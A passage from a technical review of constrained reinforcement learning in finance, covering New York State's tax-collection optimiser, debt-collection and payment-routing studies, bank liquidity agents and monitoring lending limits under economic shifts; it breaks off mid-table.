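| Enkhsaikhan and Jo | Limit on portfolio VaR | Returns and VaR violations |

None of the lending studies measured compliance with a credit-loss limit. The two card-limit studies maximised profit and reported the resulting provisions or losses, but had no limit to compare them against. The pricing study measured only expected profit, net of credit losses. A direct test would fix a loss budget in advance, let the probability of default respond to the agent's decisions, and count how many simulated years exceed the budget.

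## Debt collection

In December 2009, New York State's tax department began using a constrained MDP to decide how to pursue unpaid taxes. Its limits concerned law and staffing, not credit losses, so the project did not test whether an agent can stay within a loss budget. But the system chose actions against real debtors, while the constrained agents in the previous section ran only in simulations or on past prices.

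*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) explains the method, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the results. Both teams came mainly from the department and from IBM, which built the system, so they were assessing their own work.

Before 2009, the department's call centre handled every case in the same order. Staff telephoned the taxpayer, then filed a *warrant*, which is a lien on the debtor's assets, and then served a *levy*, which orders a bank or other third party to hand over money. State law requires the warrant to come before the levy. Cases were sent to field staff based on simple thresholds, such as the size of a business's debt. By the time field staff received a case, the business had often closed.

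### Removing forbidden actions

The new system describes each taxpayer with about 200 features, such as total debt, last year's tax payments and days since the last warrant. A rules engine checks these features against about 300 legal and business rules and marks each action as allowed or forbidden for that taxpayer. For example, the department may not levy a taxpayer who has no completed warrant, send a letter to an invalid address, or write to someone with an active promise to pay within 30 days.

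This is an action mask. The rules stay outside the learned model, so staff can read and change them without knowing how the model works.

### Estimating what an action is worth

A warrant often brings in nothing at once, and its main value may lie in the levy it makes possible later. The system therefore estimates the long-run return Q of each action in repeated rounds:

$$Q_k(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}\big(s',\pi^{*}_k(s')\big)\big]$$

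In round k, the value of an action is the money it collects now plus the discounted value of what the department does next. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the department will take the best action next, whereas this method assumes it will follow π*, the best allocation of actions that respects the rules and the staff limits.

Suppose a levy next month would collect $600 and the monthly discount factor is 0.99. An ordinary agent values the warrant at $594. If staff have time to levy only one in three such debtors, the warrant is worth $198 on average. An agent that ignores the staff limit will file more warrants than staff can act on.

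The deployed algorithm also divides the difference between an action's value and the best action's value by the time until the next decision, because the intervals between decisions vary. A regression program sorts taxpayers into segments whose members respond similarly to each action, then fits a separate linear model to each segment. The training data covered a few hundred thousand taxpayers at five to ten past dates each, or about a million records. The agent learned only from these records and did not experiment on taxpayers.

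Taxpayers in one segment had no warrant but at least one known source of money. The system assigned warrants to 5,103 of them and no action to 152. A levy needs a source of money, so Abe and colleagues see these assignments as a sign that the agent was planning ahead.

### Allocating staff time

The system then decides how many taxpayers in each segment should receive each action. Abe and colleagues publish these examples of the time each action takes and the daily caps:

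| Action | Staff hours per case | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Telephone call | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Wage garnishment | 0.01 | 10 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Field visit | 0.625 | 5,000 |
| Transfer to a district office | 0 | 5,910 |

The call centre had 225 staff hours a day, enough for about 1,607 calls if staff did nothing else, so it would run out of hours before reaching the cap of 2,000. A transfer takes no time itself but creates work for the office that receives the case, and the model's estimate of a transfer's value accounts for that work.

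Let M(x, a) be the number of taxpayers in segment x who receive action a, R(x, a) the estimated value of that action, C(x, a) the hours it takes and n_x the size of the segment. The system solves

$$\max_{M\ge0}\sum_{x,a}R(x,a)\,M(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x,a}C(x,a)\,M(x,a)\le B,\qquad \sum_a M(x,a)=n_x$$

where B is the number of hours available. (The paper's printed constraints add M once per taxpayer instead of once per segment, which would count the same hours many times. The version here follows the paper's definition of M.) In practice, each office has its own hours and caps, and the program splits the segments further so that everyone in a group has the same permitted actions. "No action" counts as an action, so every taxpayer gets exactly one.

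This is a *linear programme*, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly. Suppose a call is worth $70 for each of 1,000 taxpayers and $28 for each of another 1,000. The solution is to call everyone in the first group, which takes 140 hours, and 607 people in the second. One more staff hour would bring in $200. That figure is the Lagrange multiplier for staff time, and the solver finds it without the swings described in the section on training.

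The drawback is that similar taxpayers can receive different treatment. In one published segment, the system transferred 201 taxpayers to a district office and took no action on the other 1,424. If all 1,625 were eligible for transfer, the policy gave each a 12% chance of being transferred.

After the allocation, another program resolves conflicts between related taxpayers, for instance when the system would send them to different offices. Miller and colleagues report that the system handled more than 30,000 automated actions a week and sent staff more than 8,000 pieces of work. A project team of 5 to 15 people checked the rules and allocations.

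### Why the limit covers today's taxpayers

A standard constrained MDP limits the discounted cost over a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions from the start onwards. Abe and colleagues replaced this with a limit on the present population:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu,\,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B\qquad\text{became}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu,\,\pi}\big[C(s,a)\big]\le B'$$

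where μ is the current mix of taxpayers. One reason is that staff hours do not carry over. A trajectory limit would let the department plan 400 hours of calls today and 50 tomorrow, but the call centre has 225 hours on each day. The other reason is practical. The agent can check the new limit against the records in every round of learning, without predicting future costs, and this keeps the allocation a linear programme.

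The replacement assumes that the mix of taxpayers stays the same under the new policy. The expected cost is then the same in every period, and the two limits are equivalent when B′ = (1 − γ)B. Abe and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because today's collection actions will not change the mix much.

Suppose the new policy files so many warrants that 4,000 taxpayers a day become ready for a levy. The call centre can serve at most 2,500 levies in 225 hours. The centre will not exceed its hours, because the system allocates actions using the hours actually available. But if the model learned from a population with fewer taxpayers waiting for a levy, it will have overvalued the warrants, which reduces revenue.

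The same error could cause a lender to breach its credit-loss limit. A loan approved today can default years later, so losses on current borrowers may stay low while the policy fills the portfolio with riskier loans. The lender would have to predict how the portfolio will change, a step that Abe and colleagues were able to skip.

### Tests on old records

Before launch, Abe and colleagues used importance weighting to compare the new policy with the department's old one, whose probabilities they had to estimate from the records. The new policy scored higher, and its score rose over six rounds of learning. However, the method reweights only one decision at a time and counts the money later collected under the old policy. This stops the weights from multiplying over a sequence of decisions, but it leaves out any gain or loss from the new policy's later decisions.

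They also tested the method on two marketing data sets, one from a charity's donation mailings and one from the retailer Saks Fifth Avenue, using made-up staff limits. They compared an agent that took the limits into account while learning with one that applied them only when allocating actions. The agent that learned with the limits did better in the later rounds on both data sets. On the donation data, its final advantage was about 4% of the old policy's reward. Because both agents applied the limits when allocating actions, the results are evidence that the method increases returns but not that it reduces breaches.

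### Results in 2010

Revenue from delinquent taxes rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with a usual increase of 2% to 4%. The department filed 9% fewer warrants and served 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) add, in a shorter paper with the same title as the first, that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these actions.

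Subtracting the usual growth from the $83 million leaves about $43 million to $63 million, and Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million. But the estimate comes from comparing two years without a control group, so it cannot separate the system's effect from other changes between those years.

Miller and colleagues argue that other conditions should have held revenue back. The call centre was short of staff until October 2010, and 2009 had been a record year, so the department had forecast growth of only 3%, nearly all of it from the new system. But one good year is weak evidence, since they also report that revenue rose by 6% in 2009, again above the usual range, partly because banks had started matching their customers against the state's list of debtors.

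The higher revenue per warrant is more informative. If the department had stopped filing the least productive 9% of warrants, and those had brought in nothing, the average would have risen by about 10%. It rose by more than that, so the remaining warrants must have brought in more money each. Better targeting could explain this, but so could a recovering economy or larger debts.

The department could have settled the question by leaving a random tenth of cases under the old rules. The system could run two models side by side until one was clearly better, but neither full paper reports such a trial against the old rules.

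The papers also don't report how often the system broke a rule or exceeded its staff hours. They measure the effect on debtors by the number of warrants and levies, which doesn't show how many levies were mistaken, how many people could no longer pay their rent, or whether poorer taxpayers faced more enforcement. In IBM's *New York State Recovers Millions of Dollars in Tax Debt* (2011), the state's tax commissioner said that in many cases the analysis showed a less intrusive step would work as well. That fits the fall in warrants, but the claim concerns revenue rather than hardship.

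### Later information about the department

Later documents contain little about the system. *Using Data in Audit Operations* (Carzo and Dence, 2019) describes a tool for choosing tax audits that has the same name as the collection system, the Case Identification and Selection System, but does not mention the optimiser. *Automating the Levy Process* (O'Leary, 2019) reports more than 156,000 levies in the 2018–19 fiscal year, which brought in almost $145 million. Levies had brought in more than $150 million a year around 2010.

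Total tax collections by the department's enforcement division rose from $1.6 billion in 2019–20 to $2.0 billion in 2024–25, according to the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance's *Department operations*. None of these documents shows whether the department still uses the optimiser, so these figures are not evidence for or against it.

*Audits and reports issued during the week ending September 18, 2021* (2021), a post on the legal blog NYPPL, summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller. For many of the tax debts they reviewed, auditors could not tell from the files whether staff had searched properly for the taxpayer's assets before closing the case. The Comptroller's *State Audits by Agency or Authority* lists a follow-up in March 2023.

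The summary does not mention the optimiser, but the optimiser used the number of known sources of money as a feature, so an incomplete search could make a debtor look unable to pay. A model trained on files with incomplete searches would learn not to pursue similar debtors, and a limit on staff hours would not reveal the mistake.

### Newer studies without a limit on harm

Three newer studies apply reinforcement learning to collecting private debts. None reports a limit on harm to debtors, and only one reports results from live use.

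*Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning* compares learned strategies with a rule-based one on customer data. Standard Q-learning generally did worse than the rules, while conservative Q-learning roughly matched them. This would be expected if standard Q-learning overrates actions that are rare in the records, as described in the section on testing. Conservative Q-learning did significantly better than the rules for general-purpose instalment loans, but was weaker for credit cards and overdrafts. The paper suggests that the agent favoured higher-value cases and that separate models for each product might help.

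The study reduces the reward when a customer leaves, using a coefficient that represents the lost future profit. This is a fixed penalty, not a limit, and it measures harm to the lender. The agent receives no penalty for a distressed customer who stays because no other bank will take them. If the coefficient reflected each customer's expected profit, the agent would also treat the most profitable customers most gently.

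*Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025) describes a live system that sets discounts on overdue debts at a large financial institution. The team trained policies on past data using imitation and offline reinforcement learning. Because repayments arrive slowly, they based the reward on models that predict the long-term value of each agreement. In live use, a bandit algorithm chose among the policies based on their results. The paper reports lower average discounts and higher collections than under the established policies, but its abstract gives no figures. The stated goals are to recover more debt and reduce negotiation costs, and they include no cap on any outcome for debtors.

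A lender can offer smaller discounts and collect more money while fewer people settle their debts. Suppose 100 people each owe €1,000. With a 40% discount, 30 accept and the lender collects €18,000. With a 20% discount, 25 accept and it collects €20,000. Both reported measures improve, but five people who would have settled remain in debt, and the other 25 each pay €200 more. A lender concerned about debtors should also report how many people settle and how many keep up with the agreed payments.

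*When Less Is More?* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studies harsh collection steps on microloans, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about missed payments. Collectors usually followed a strict sequence of such steps. The paper uses detailed past data to derive two alternative strategies, one that treats each missed instalment separately and one that plans over the whole loan.

The first strategy used 49% fewer harsh actions than the collectors had, and the second used 60% fewer. The whole-loan strategy took very few actions early and became harsher later. It generally recovered more money than the instalment strategy and other common strategies, which suggests that planning ahead matters here.

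Of the three studies, this one comes closest to measuring harm to debtors, but it counts harsh actions without measuring the distress each one caused. The reduction in those actions also came from optimising collections, not from a limit on them. For borrowers from good socio-economic backgrounds, one of the two gentler strategies worked best, depending on when they missed a payment. For the others, the original harsh sequence was more effective. An agent that follows this finding would concentrate harsh treatment on poorer borrowers. If a lender considers contacting a borrower's friends unacceptable, it should forbid the action with a mask, whatever the effect on repayments.

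### Policies that staff can check

*Optimal recovery of unsecured debt via interpretable reinforcement learning* (Mark, Chehrazi and colleagues, 2022) constrains the shape of the policy so that staff can understand it. The paper models repayments as a random process in which each account has a balance and a repayment rate. The rate jumps when the debtor makes a payment or the collector acts, then drifts back towards its normal level. For example, if the normal rate is 0.1 payments a month and a call raises it to 0.3, it might fall to about 0.17 after two months. The agent's reward is the money repaid minus the cost of its actions.

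They require the policy to follow two rules. The collector should not act more forcefully when the repayment rate is higher, or less forcefully when the balance is higher. Training subtracts a penalty wherever the policy π(y, w), which sets the strength of the action, slopes the wrong way:

$$H=\eta_1\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial y}\Big)+\eta_2\max\Big(0,-\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial w}\Big)$$

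The weights η₁ and η₂ are fixed, so the penalty discourages exceptions but does not rule them out. Earlier researchers had mathematically derived the best policy for a simulated debt problem of this type, which gave the team a benchmark. The team reports comparable performance with less variation between training runs.

The two rules help a reviewer spot odd decisions, such as a burst of calls to someone who is already paying. They do not protect debtors, because the model counts only the collector's costs. If two people owe the same amount, the rules require at least as much pressure on the one less likely to pay, even if that person has just lost a job. To protect such people, the lender would need separate limits, such as a cap on the number of contacts or a ban on enforcement during hardship.

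## Payments: routing and liquidity

An agent could learn to make two different kinds of payment decisions. A merchant's system chooses which *gateway*, a service usually owned by a bank, will process a customer's payment. A bank chooses how much money to commit each morning for payments to other banks, and how quickly to release those payments during the day.

Routing payments is easier than making lending decisions. *Maximizing Success Rate of Payment Routing using Non-stationary Bandits* (Chaudhary, Rai and Gupta, 2024) describes a system that learns within 15 to 30 seconds whether a payment succeeded, while a lender may wait months to learn of a default. One customer's payment also rarely affects the next customer's, so a bandit algorithm is often enough. There is no record of how a payment would have fared at another gateway, but trying one risks only a failed payment, which is less serious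 than a bad loan.

The merchant can check some limits within minutes. In the earlier lending example, ruling out a 1% breach rate took 299 months without a breach. With a cap on payments per second, the merchant gets one observation each second, or 299 in about five minutes. The observations have to come from the busiest part of the day, because a gateway with little traffic cannot exceed its cap.

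Overload is the main exception to this picture, because a router that sends every payment to the best gateway can overload it until it performs worse than the others. *An AI-powered Smart Routing Solution for Payment Systems* (Bygari, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) attributes some payment failures to wrong passwords, which no router can prevent, and others to a bank's server being down or a gateway receiving more traffic than it can handle. A bandit does not model how its own routing affects a gateway's later performance, so the merchant needs a separate cap on traffic.

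### The Dream11 experiment

Dream11 is an Indian fantasy sports platform where traffic can rise to 100 times its usual level. Each payment gateway it uses has a strict cap on payments per second, and Dream11 has promised each one a minimum number of payments over the long term.

Chaudhary and colleagues used *non-stationary* bandits, which give more weight to recent payments because success rates keep changing. The one that performed best, sliding-window UCB (upper confidence bound), chooses the gateway with the highest value of

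$$y_g+c\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_g}}$$

where y_g is gateway g's recent success rate, N_g is the number of payments behind that estimate, and c sets the amount of exploration. Suppose c is 0.2 and the last 200 payments include 190 through one gateway and 10 through another. The bonuses are 1.5 and 6.3 percentage points, so the router will try the neglected gateway if its estimated success rate is less than 4.9 points behind.

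The printed definition does not produce this behaviour, because it extends each gateway's window back until it contains W payments. N_g is then the same for every gateway, so the bonuses are equal and cannot change the ranking. The usual version counts the last W payments across all gateways, and Dream11's software may have done the same.

The team first tested several algorithms in a simulator built from more than 100 million payments made during one week in December 2022. They estimated a gateway's success rate at each moment by averaging the 25 payments before it and the 25 after it. Even if the true rate stayed at 80%, an average of 50 payments would have a standard error of 5.7 points, so the simulated rate would often swing between about 69% and 91%. This noise may have favoured algorithms that quickly discount older payments. One of the three finalists, a version of Thompson sampling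 (which chooses gateways using random draws from its estimated distributions of their success rates), kept the equivalent of only 2.5 payments in memory for each gateway.

The live experiment is the strongest evidence on routing. Over 60 days in April and May 2023, Dream11 randomly assigned about 10% of roughly 240 million payments to its existing rules and about 30% to each of three learning algorithms. Sliding-window UCB had the largest gain over the rules, 0.92% over one month.

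Chaudhary and colleagues don't say whether that gain is relative or in percentage points. They plot differences between daily success rates, which suggests percentage points, but don't publish the rates. If 80% of payments succeeded under the rules, a gain of 0.92 percentage points would mean 9,200 more successful payments per million, while a relative gain of 0.92% would mean about 7,400.

Either gain is far too large to be explained by sampling error. At an 80% success rate and with even traffic, 25 days of data would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. The true margin is wider because an outage makes many payments fail together, but the team reports that the gain is statistically significant.

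However, the four methods shared the same gateways, so the experiment does not show what would happen if one of them handled all the traffic. Suppose the best gateway accepts 4,000 payments a second and total traffic peaks at 10,000. A method with 30% of the traffic could send all 3,000 of its payments there if the other methods together sent no more than 1,000. If it handled all the traffic, it would have to send at least 6,000 elsewhere.

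The experiment also provides no evidence that the learning algorithms respected the limits. Chaudhary and colleagues list the caps and minimum volumes as requirements, but neither appears in any of their policy formulas. They do not explain how the system enforced these limits or report how often it breached them.

### Enforcing a cap and a minimum together

An action mask works well for enforcing a cap on payments per second, because it can remove a gateway that has reached the cap. Servers that work in parallel must reserve a slot under the cap before they send a payment, as with the credit headroom discussed earlier.

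A minimum volume is harder because the router can satisfy it at any time until the deadline, and waiting may make it impossible. Suppose a merchant owes a gateway one million payments by the end of the month and the gateway accepts at most 10 a second. It can take 864,000 in a day, so a router that leaves the whole commitment until the last day will break the contract. The merchant can avoid this by requiring

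$$m\le u\,T$$

where m is the number of payments still owed, u is the cap per second and T is the number of seconds left. When m gets close to the right-hand side, the router must send payments to that gateway whatever its success rate. In practice, the merchant should replace uT with a forecast of the payments that will actually arrive, because traffic at night may be well below the cap.

The commitment causes payment failures that no learning algorithm can prevent. If the gateway's success rate is two percentage points below that of the best alternative, sending it one million payments will result in 20,000 extra failures.

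Juspay, an Indian company that routes payments for merchants, says that more than 95% of its merchants use fixed rules, partly because rules make it easier to meet volume commitments. Hyperswitch's *Intelligent Routing*, which covers Juspay's platform for developers, lists percentage splits between processors and routing by recent success as separate strategies.

### Juspay's results

Juspay's learning router starts with the gateways eligible for a payment, then sends most traffic to the one with the best recent results. A separate health score, which Juspay compares to a PID controller, rises and falls with each gateway's performance. When the score drops below the merchant's threshold, the router stops exploring that gateway for a set period, then tries it again with a few payments.

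For one large quick-commerce merchant, the router averaged a success rate of 83.19% over 21 days, compared with 82.60% for fixed rules, a gain of 0.59 percentage points (0.71% relative). On the ninth day the rules were 5% behind because one gateway was performing poorly but had not fallen below the threshold. If the 5% means percentage points and traffic was the same each day, that day accounts for about 40% of the average gain.

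In 2025, Juspay also claimed an improvement of up to 1.15% for a router based on control theory. In both cases, the company is reporting on its own product. In its account of the 21-day comparison, Juspay does not explain how it divided payments between the two methods, so the evidence is weaker than that from Dream11's randomised experiment.

Razorpay, another Indian payment company, routes payments without a bandit. Bygari and colleagues describe a system that filters gateways with business rules and a model that predicts outages. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then ranks the remaining gateways for each payment. Its inputs include the payment method and bank, so it can learn which gateways work better for each kind of payment, whereas Dream11's bandit did not use details about the customer. Razorpay reports a 4–6% improvement in success rates.

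A merchant may also care about fees. *An ML approach for routing payment transactions* describes a router at Swiggy, a food delivery company, that divides each gateway's predicted chance of success by its fee. In an A/B test against fixed rules, the router lowered gateway costs by about 7% with the same success rate. But dividing by the fee applies a fixed penalty without limiting how much the success rate can fall. A gateway with an 80% chance of success and a 1.8% fee scores higher than one with an 84% chance and a 2% fee. On a €50 order with a €10 profit, the cheaper gateway saves at most €0.10 in fees and loses €0.40 in expected profit. A merchant that needs to protect its success rate could instead choose the cheapest gateway whose predicted chance of success is within one percentage point of the highest.

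### What exploration costs

Suppose a router handles one million payments and sends 1% of them to a gateway that is five percentage points worse than the best one. The expected number of extra failures is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.01\times0.05=500$$

If at most a share e of n payments is used for exploration and no gateway's success rate is more than Δ below the best, exploration causes at most enΔ extra failures on average. The merchant controls e but may not know Δ, because a gateway that was five percentage points worse yesterday may be down today. The table assumes that the best gateway succeeds 85% of the time and that all exploratory payments go to one other gateway.

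| Share explored | Extra failures per million, gateway 5 points worse | Extra failures per million, gateway down | Payments needed for 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 8,500 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 42,500 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 85,000 | 2,000 |

Juspay sends about 5–10% of payments to each gateway for exploration, so stopping that exploration during an outage is important. Dream11's third finalist explored even more. Its printed formula sends a random 20% of payments to each gateway, so with three gateways, the two that look worse would get 40% of all payments.

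A low cap on exploration slows learning for merchants with few payments, as the last column shows. At Dream11's average of four million payments a day, 1% exploration collects 200 observations in about seven minutes. A merchant with 1,000 payments a day would need 20 days, and by then the early observations would be too old to be useful. This may be why the Juspay merchants that use the learning router typically have high volumes.

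A cap on exploration also does not limit all the failures that learning causes. At a success rate of 80%, an estimate based on 200 payments has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the router may send nearly all its traffic to the wrong gateway even if it explores only 1% of the time. Razorpay and Juspay both retry a failed payment immediately on the next gateway on the list, so some of the 500 extra failures would not become lost sales.

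The merchant also has to make sure that its cap is switched on, because a router can have a saved limit that has no effect. Hyperswitch's *Auth-Rate Routing* documents a setting for the share of payments used for exploration and another that pauses gateways with low success rates. For card payments, the merchant must enable a separate feature before the router uses the chosen share. Turning off automatic tuning also turns off the pausing rule until the merchant enables it again.

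### How banks choose their liquidity

High-value payment systems settle transfers between large financial institutions. Most settle each payment immediately and in full, so a bank needs *liquidity*, meaning money available in the system, before it can pay. It can get liquidity from the central bank by pledging assets as collateral, which is costly, or wait for payments from other banks, which delays its own customers' payments.

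Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice with researchers from the Bank of Canada, Google and the University of California. A journal published a later version in 2025. In their model, a bank starts the day with liquidity ℓ₀. In each period it has payment requests P_t, sends a share x_t of them and receives R_t from the other bank:

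$$P_t x_t\le \ell_{t-1},\qquad \ell_t=\ell_{t-1}-P_t x_t+R_t$$

Committing a dollar in the morning costs 0.1, delaying a dollar of payments by one period costs 0.2, and borrowing a dollar at the end of the day costs 0.4. The agent tries to minimise the total cost.

The model's settlement rules prevent a bank from sending more than it has and require it to complete every payment by the end of the day. If the bank runs short, it automatically borrows the difference from the central bank, which always lends. The agent cannot break either rule, so the study tests whether it can find cheap policies, but not whether it can learn to respect a limit.

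Castro and colleagues fixed the payment rule at "send as much as possible" and trained only the morning decision. They compare this to a bandit problem, except that each bank's results depend on what the other bank has learned so far.

In the simplest case, the day had two periods. Bank A had to pay nothing in the first and 0.15 in the second, while bank B had to pay 0.15 and then 0.05, all measured as shares of available collateral. The best choice was for B to commit 0.2 and A to commit nothing, because B's first payment would cover A's second. Over 50 training runs, both agents moved close to these choices within 50 simulated days, although neither was told about the other bank or its payments.

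This example also shows how one bank's policy can hurt another. If B committed only 0.05, it could send A only 0.05 in the first period. A would have to borrow the other 0.10 at the end of the day, at a cost of 0.04, even though its own decision had not changed. B has a reason to avoid this here, because its own cost would rise from 0.02 to 0.085, but B does not count A's loss when it decides.

The more realistic version had twelve periods and used 380 business days of payments between two members of Canada's Large Value Transfer System. Both agents reduced their costs, which levelled off after about 60 training episodes. But neither agent settled on a single amount of liquidity. Castro and colleagues suggest this was because each agent's environment kept changing as the other learned. They had no formula for the best answer in this case, so they compared the results with a brute-force search.

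The results also depended on the cost of delay, which outsiders cannot observe. When delay cost less than morning liquidity, A learned to commit less liquidity in the morning and wait for B's payments. The study trained only two agents at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if many banks learned to wait for one another.

### Low cost is not a borrowing limit

An agent that minimises cost may borrow far more often than a bank would accept. Ignore delays for a moment and use the same prices. Another dollar in the morning costs 0.1 and saves 0.4 on a day when the bank runs short. The cheapest policy therefore adds liquidity until the chance of a shortage is

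$$\frac{0.1}{0.4}=25\%$$

A bank that wants to borrow on no more than 1% of days would need either a separate chance constraint or a borrowing cost of 10 instead of 0.4. Delay costs would bring the share of days on which it borrows below 25%, but nothing in the objective would bring it to 1%. Castro and colleagues note that real banks rarely borrow from the central bank at the end of the day.

For "send as much as possible" to be the best rule, the bank must also be able to split its payments. Suppose a bank has 10 in liquidity, a request for 4 that it can split and a later request for 8 that it cannot. If it sends the full 4, it has only 6 left and cannot make the second payment without new money, so it should send at most 2 now. *Discrete Payments Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, a poster by Castro, Desai and colleagues, presents a three-period version with a payment that cannot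 be split. The agent learned to hold back liquidity in this way, with the other bank following a fixed policy.

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave similar problems to a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's o3, without training it for the task. In one scenario, the model had $10, two payments of $1 waiting and a possible urgent payment of $10 in the next period, and it recommended delaying the small payments. Its answers became slightly less consistent from run to run as the scenarios grew more complex. These were recommendations in simple written scenarios, so a bank using such a model would still need a separate check on every payment.

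If many banks or merchants used similar agents, they could also make the same decisions at the same time. The International Monetary Fund raised this risk in 2026, according to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026). In routing, many merchants might leave a failing gateway at once and overload the next one. Their combined traffic could exceed that gateway's capacity even if each merchant stayed within its own cap, so the gateway needs its own limit on total traffic.

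### Rebalancing payment channels

A related liquidity problem arises on networks built on top of Bitcoin. Two parties can deposit money in a *payment channel* and then pay each other without recording every payment on the blockchain. Someone with several channels can relay payments between other people for a fee, but money tends to collect on one side of a channel, and payments then fail. The relay operator can pay for a swap that moves money between the channel and the blockchain.

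Papadis and Tassiulas (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Rebalancing Policies for Profit Maximization of Relay Nodes*, trained an agent to choose when and how much to swap. In their simulator, it performed better than other policies under most conditions. Swap fees can give the operator a strong incentive to wait. In one of their illustrations, a swap of 50 costs 5 in fees, so an operator charging a 1% relay fee would need to relay 500 to recover that cost.

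Swaps between a channel and the blockchain have hard limits. The operator cannot move more out of a channel than it holds there, and to move money in, it must have enough on the blockchain to cover the swap and its fee. The operator knows both balances, so a program can check each proposed swap before requesting it. But a swap takes about ten minutes, and in Papadis and Tassiulas's model, a swap into a channel fails if the neighbour has too little money by the time the swap arrives. The operator then gets the money back, but the channel stays empty. This contradicts their statement that a swap succeeds whenever it meets their constraints. The constraints also do not limit how much the operator can lose in fees, since profit is the objective.

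### Fraud and payment approval

Deciding whether to approve a payment is closer to lending than to routing, because the company may learn about fraud only when the cardholder disputes the payment. It also never learns whether a payment it blocked was genuine.

Payment companies have begun to combine these decisions. Amazon's *Razorpay launches Vulcan, India's first AI payments foundation model* (2026) describes a shared model whose early components have been tested on live routing, fraud and risk decisions. A merchant considering such a system would need to know whether it treats fraud loss as a limit or as a penalty.

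The difference is large during an attack. Suppose each payment is for €100, and the company earns €3 if it is genuine and loses €100 if it is fraudulent. A system that subtracts expected fraud losses from income will approve any payment with a fraud probability below about 2.9%. If 50,000 payments arrive in one day, each with a 2% fraud probability, each has an expected profit of €0.94, so the system will approve them all. The expected fraud losses total €100,000. With a daily limit of €5,000 on expected fraud losses, the system could approve only 2,500 of the payments.

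The limit still depends on the estimated probability. If the true probability is 4%, the expected loss on those 2,500 payments is €10,000, and the first disputes may arrive long after the daily limit has reset. The company could cap the total value of payments it approves from any new pattern until disputes have had time to arrive. It can check that cap immediately, even when its fraud estimates are wrong.

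## Running the agent and noticing when its limits no longer hold

A lender can lose more than it allowed even when the agent met its limit in training, passed its tests and runs behind a shield that works as designed. Engineers can repair an oscillating multiplier or a shield with a wrong model. But losses can also exceed the limit because the economy changes, the measured cost leaves something out, customers react, defaults cluster, or the agent cuts off its own supply of data. The lender has to catch these problems while the system is running.

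### The economy shifts

Suppose a lender limits its expected credit losses to 3% of the amount lent per year. Its borrowers have a 4% probability of default and a 70% loss given default, so the expected loss is 2.8%. Any default probability above 4.3% would breach the limit. A recession then raises the probability of default to 6% and the expected loss to 4.2%, even though the policy still approves the same kinds of people on the same terms. The recession has caused *distribution shift*, a change that makes the training data unrepresentative.

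Losses also show up late. If a lender records a default only after 90 days without payment, a borrower who stops paying in January enters the figures in April. In a recession that begins on January 1, every default recorded in the first quarter comes from someone who stopped paying in the autumn, so the annualised loss for that quarter is still 2.8%. It rises to 4.2% in the second quarter. A rolling twelve-month figure rises more slowly and passes 3% only at the end of May.

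Payments that are 30 days late give an earlier warning. If half of the accounts that fall 30 days behind go on to default, a portfolio of 10,000 accounts will normally have about 67 new late payers a month, and 100 at a 6% default probability. The normal monthly count varies by about 8, so the rise will usually stand out in its first month. With 1,000 accounts, the count would go from about 7 to 10, which could easily be chance.

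Payment holidays can hide this signal because a borrower on a holiday does not count as late. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) treats pandemic mortgage records as distorted for this reason. A lender should therefore count payment holidays alongside late payments.

Once the lender knows, it can tighten new lending, but the loans it has already made stay on its books. Suppose borrowers repay a random tenth of the portfolio each quarter, and the lender replaces those loans with safer ones with an expected loss of 2%. The average loss rate would take two years to fall from 4.2% to below 3%.

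### Adapting the risk model to new conditions

The lender also has to update its risk estimates using few outcomes from the new conditions. Tan trained credit-scoring models on mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from a crisis, when default rates differed sevenfold between the two periods. Features learned from borrowers' histories gave no reliable benefit in the crisis, and adding two public economic series as ordinary inputs made the predictions worse.

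Using the same series to adjust how the model weighed each borrower's history did improve its ranking of borrowers. On Freddie Mac mortgages, it raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. A better ranking helps a lender choose borrowers, but the model can still put everyone's default probability too low. Correcting those probabilities afterwards requires outcomes from the crisis itself.

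*Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* (Niu, Su and Yang, 2026) simulates a lender that adapts its risk model after an economic change and then decides whose credit limit to raise by 25%. The change is a new public programme that pays part of some borrowers' medical bills, which lowers their risk of serious delinquency. The lender has outcomes for 1,000 borrowers under the new programme and a model trained on earlier data.

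The study compared three ways of updating the model: rescaling the outputs of individual neurons, adding small corrections to the weights (LoRA), and retraining every weight. It tested each with and without seven economic restrictions. Two of these keep risk unchanged for people who were ineligible or had no qualifying bill. A third requires that, among people who received a payment, risk depend only on their earlier risk and their cash flow, to within two percentage points. The other four bound the average risk in each group.

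The table shows the profit lost per borrower per year compared with the best possible decisions, and the typical error in predicted risk, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over ten simulations.

| Update method | Lost profit, unrestricted | Lost profit, restricted | Error, unrestricted | Error, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old model) | $3.55 | – | 8.2 | – |
| Neuron rescaling | $3.31 | $3.10 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
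| LoRA | $3.44 | $3.09 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
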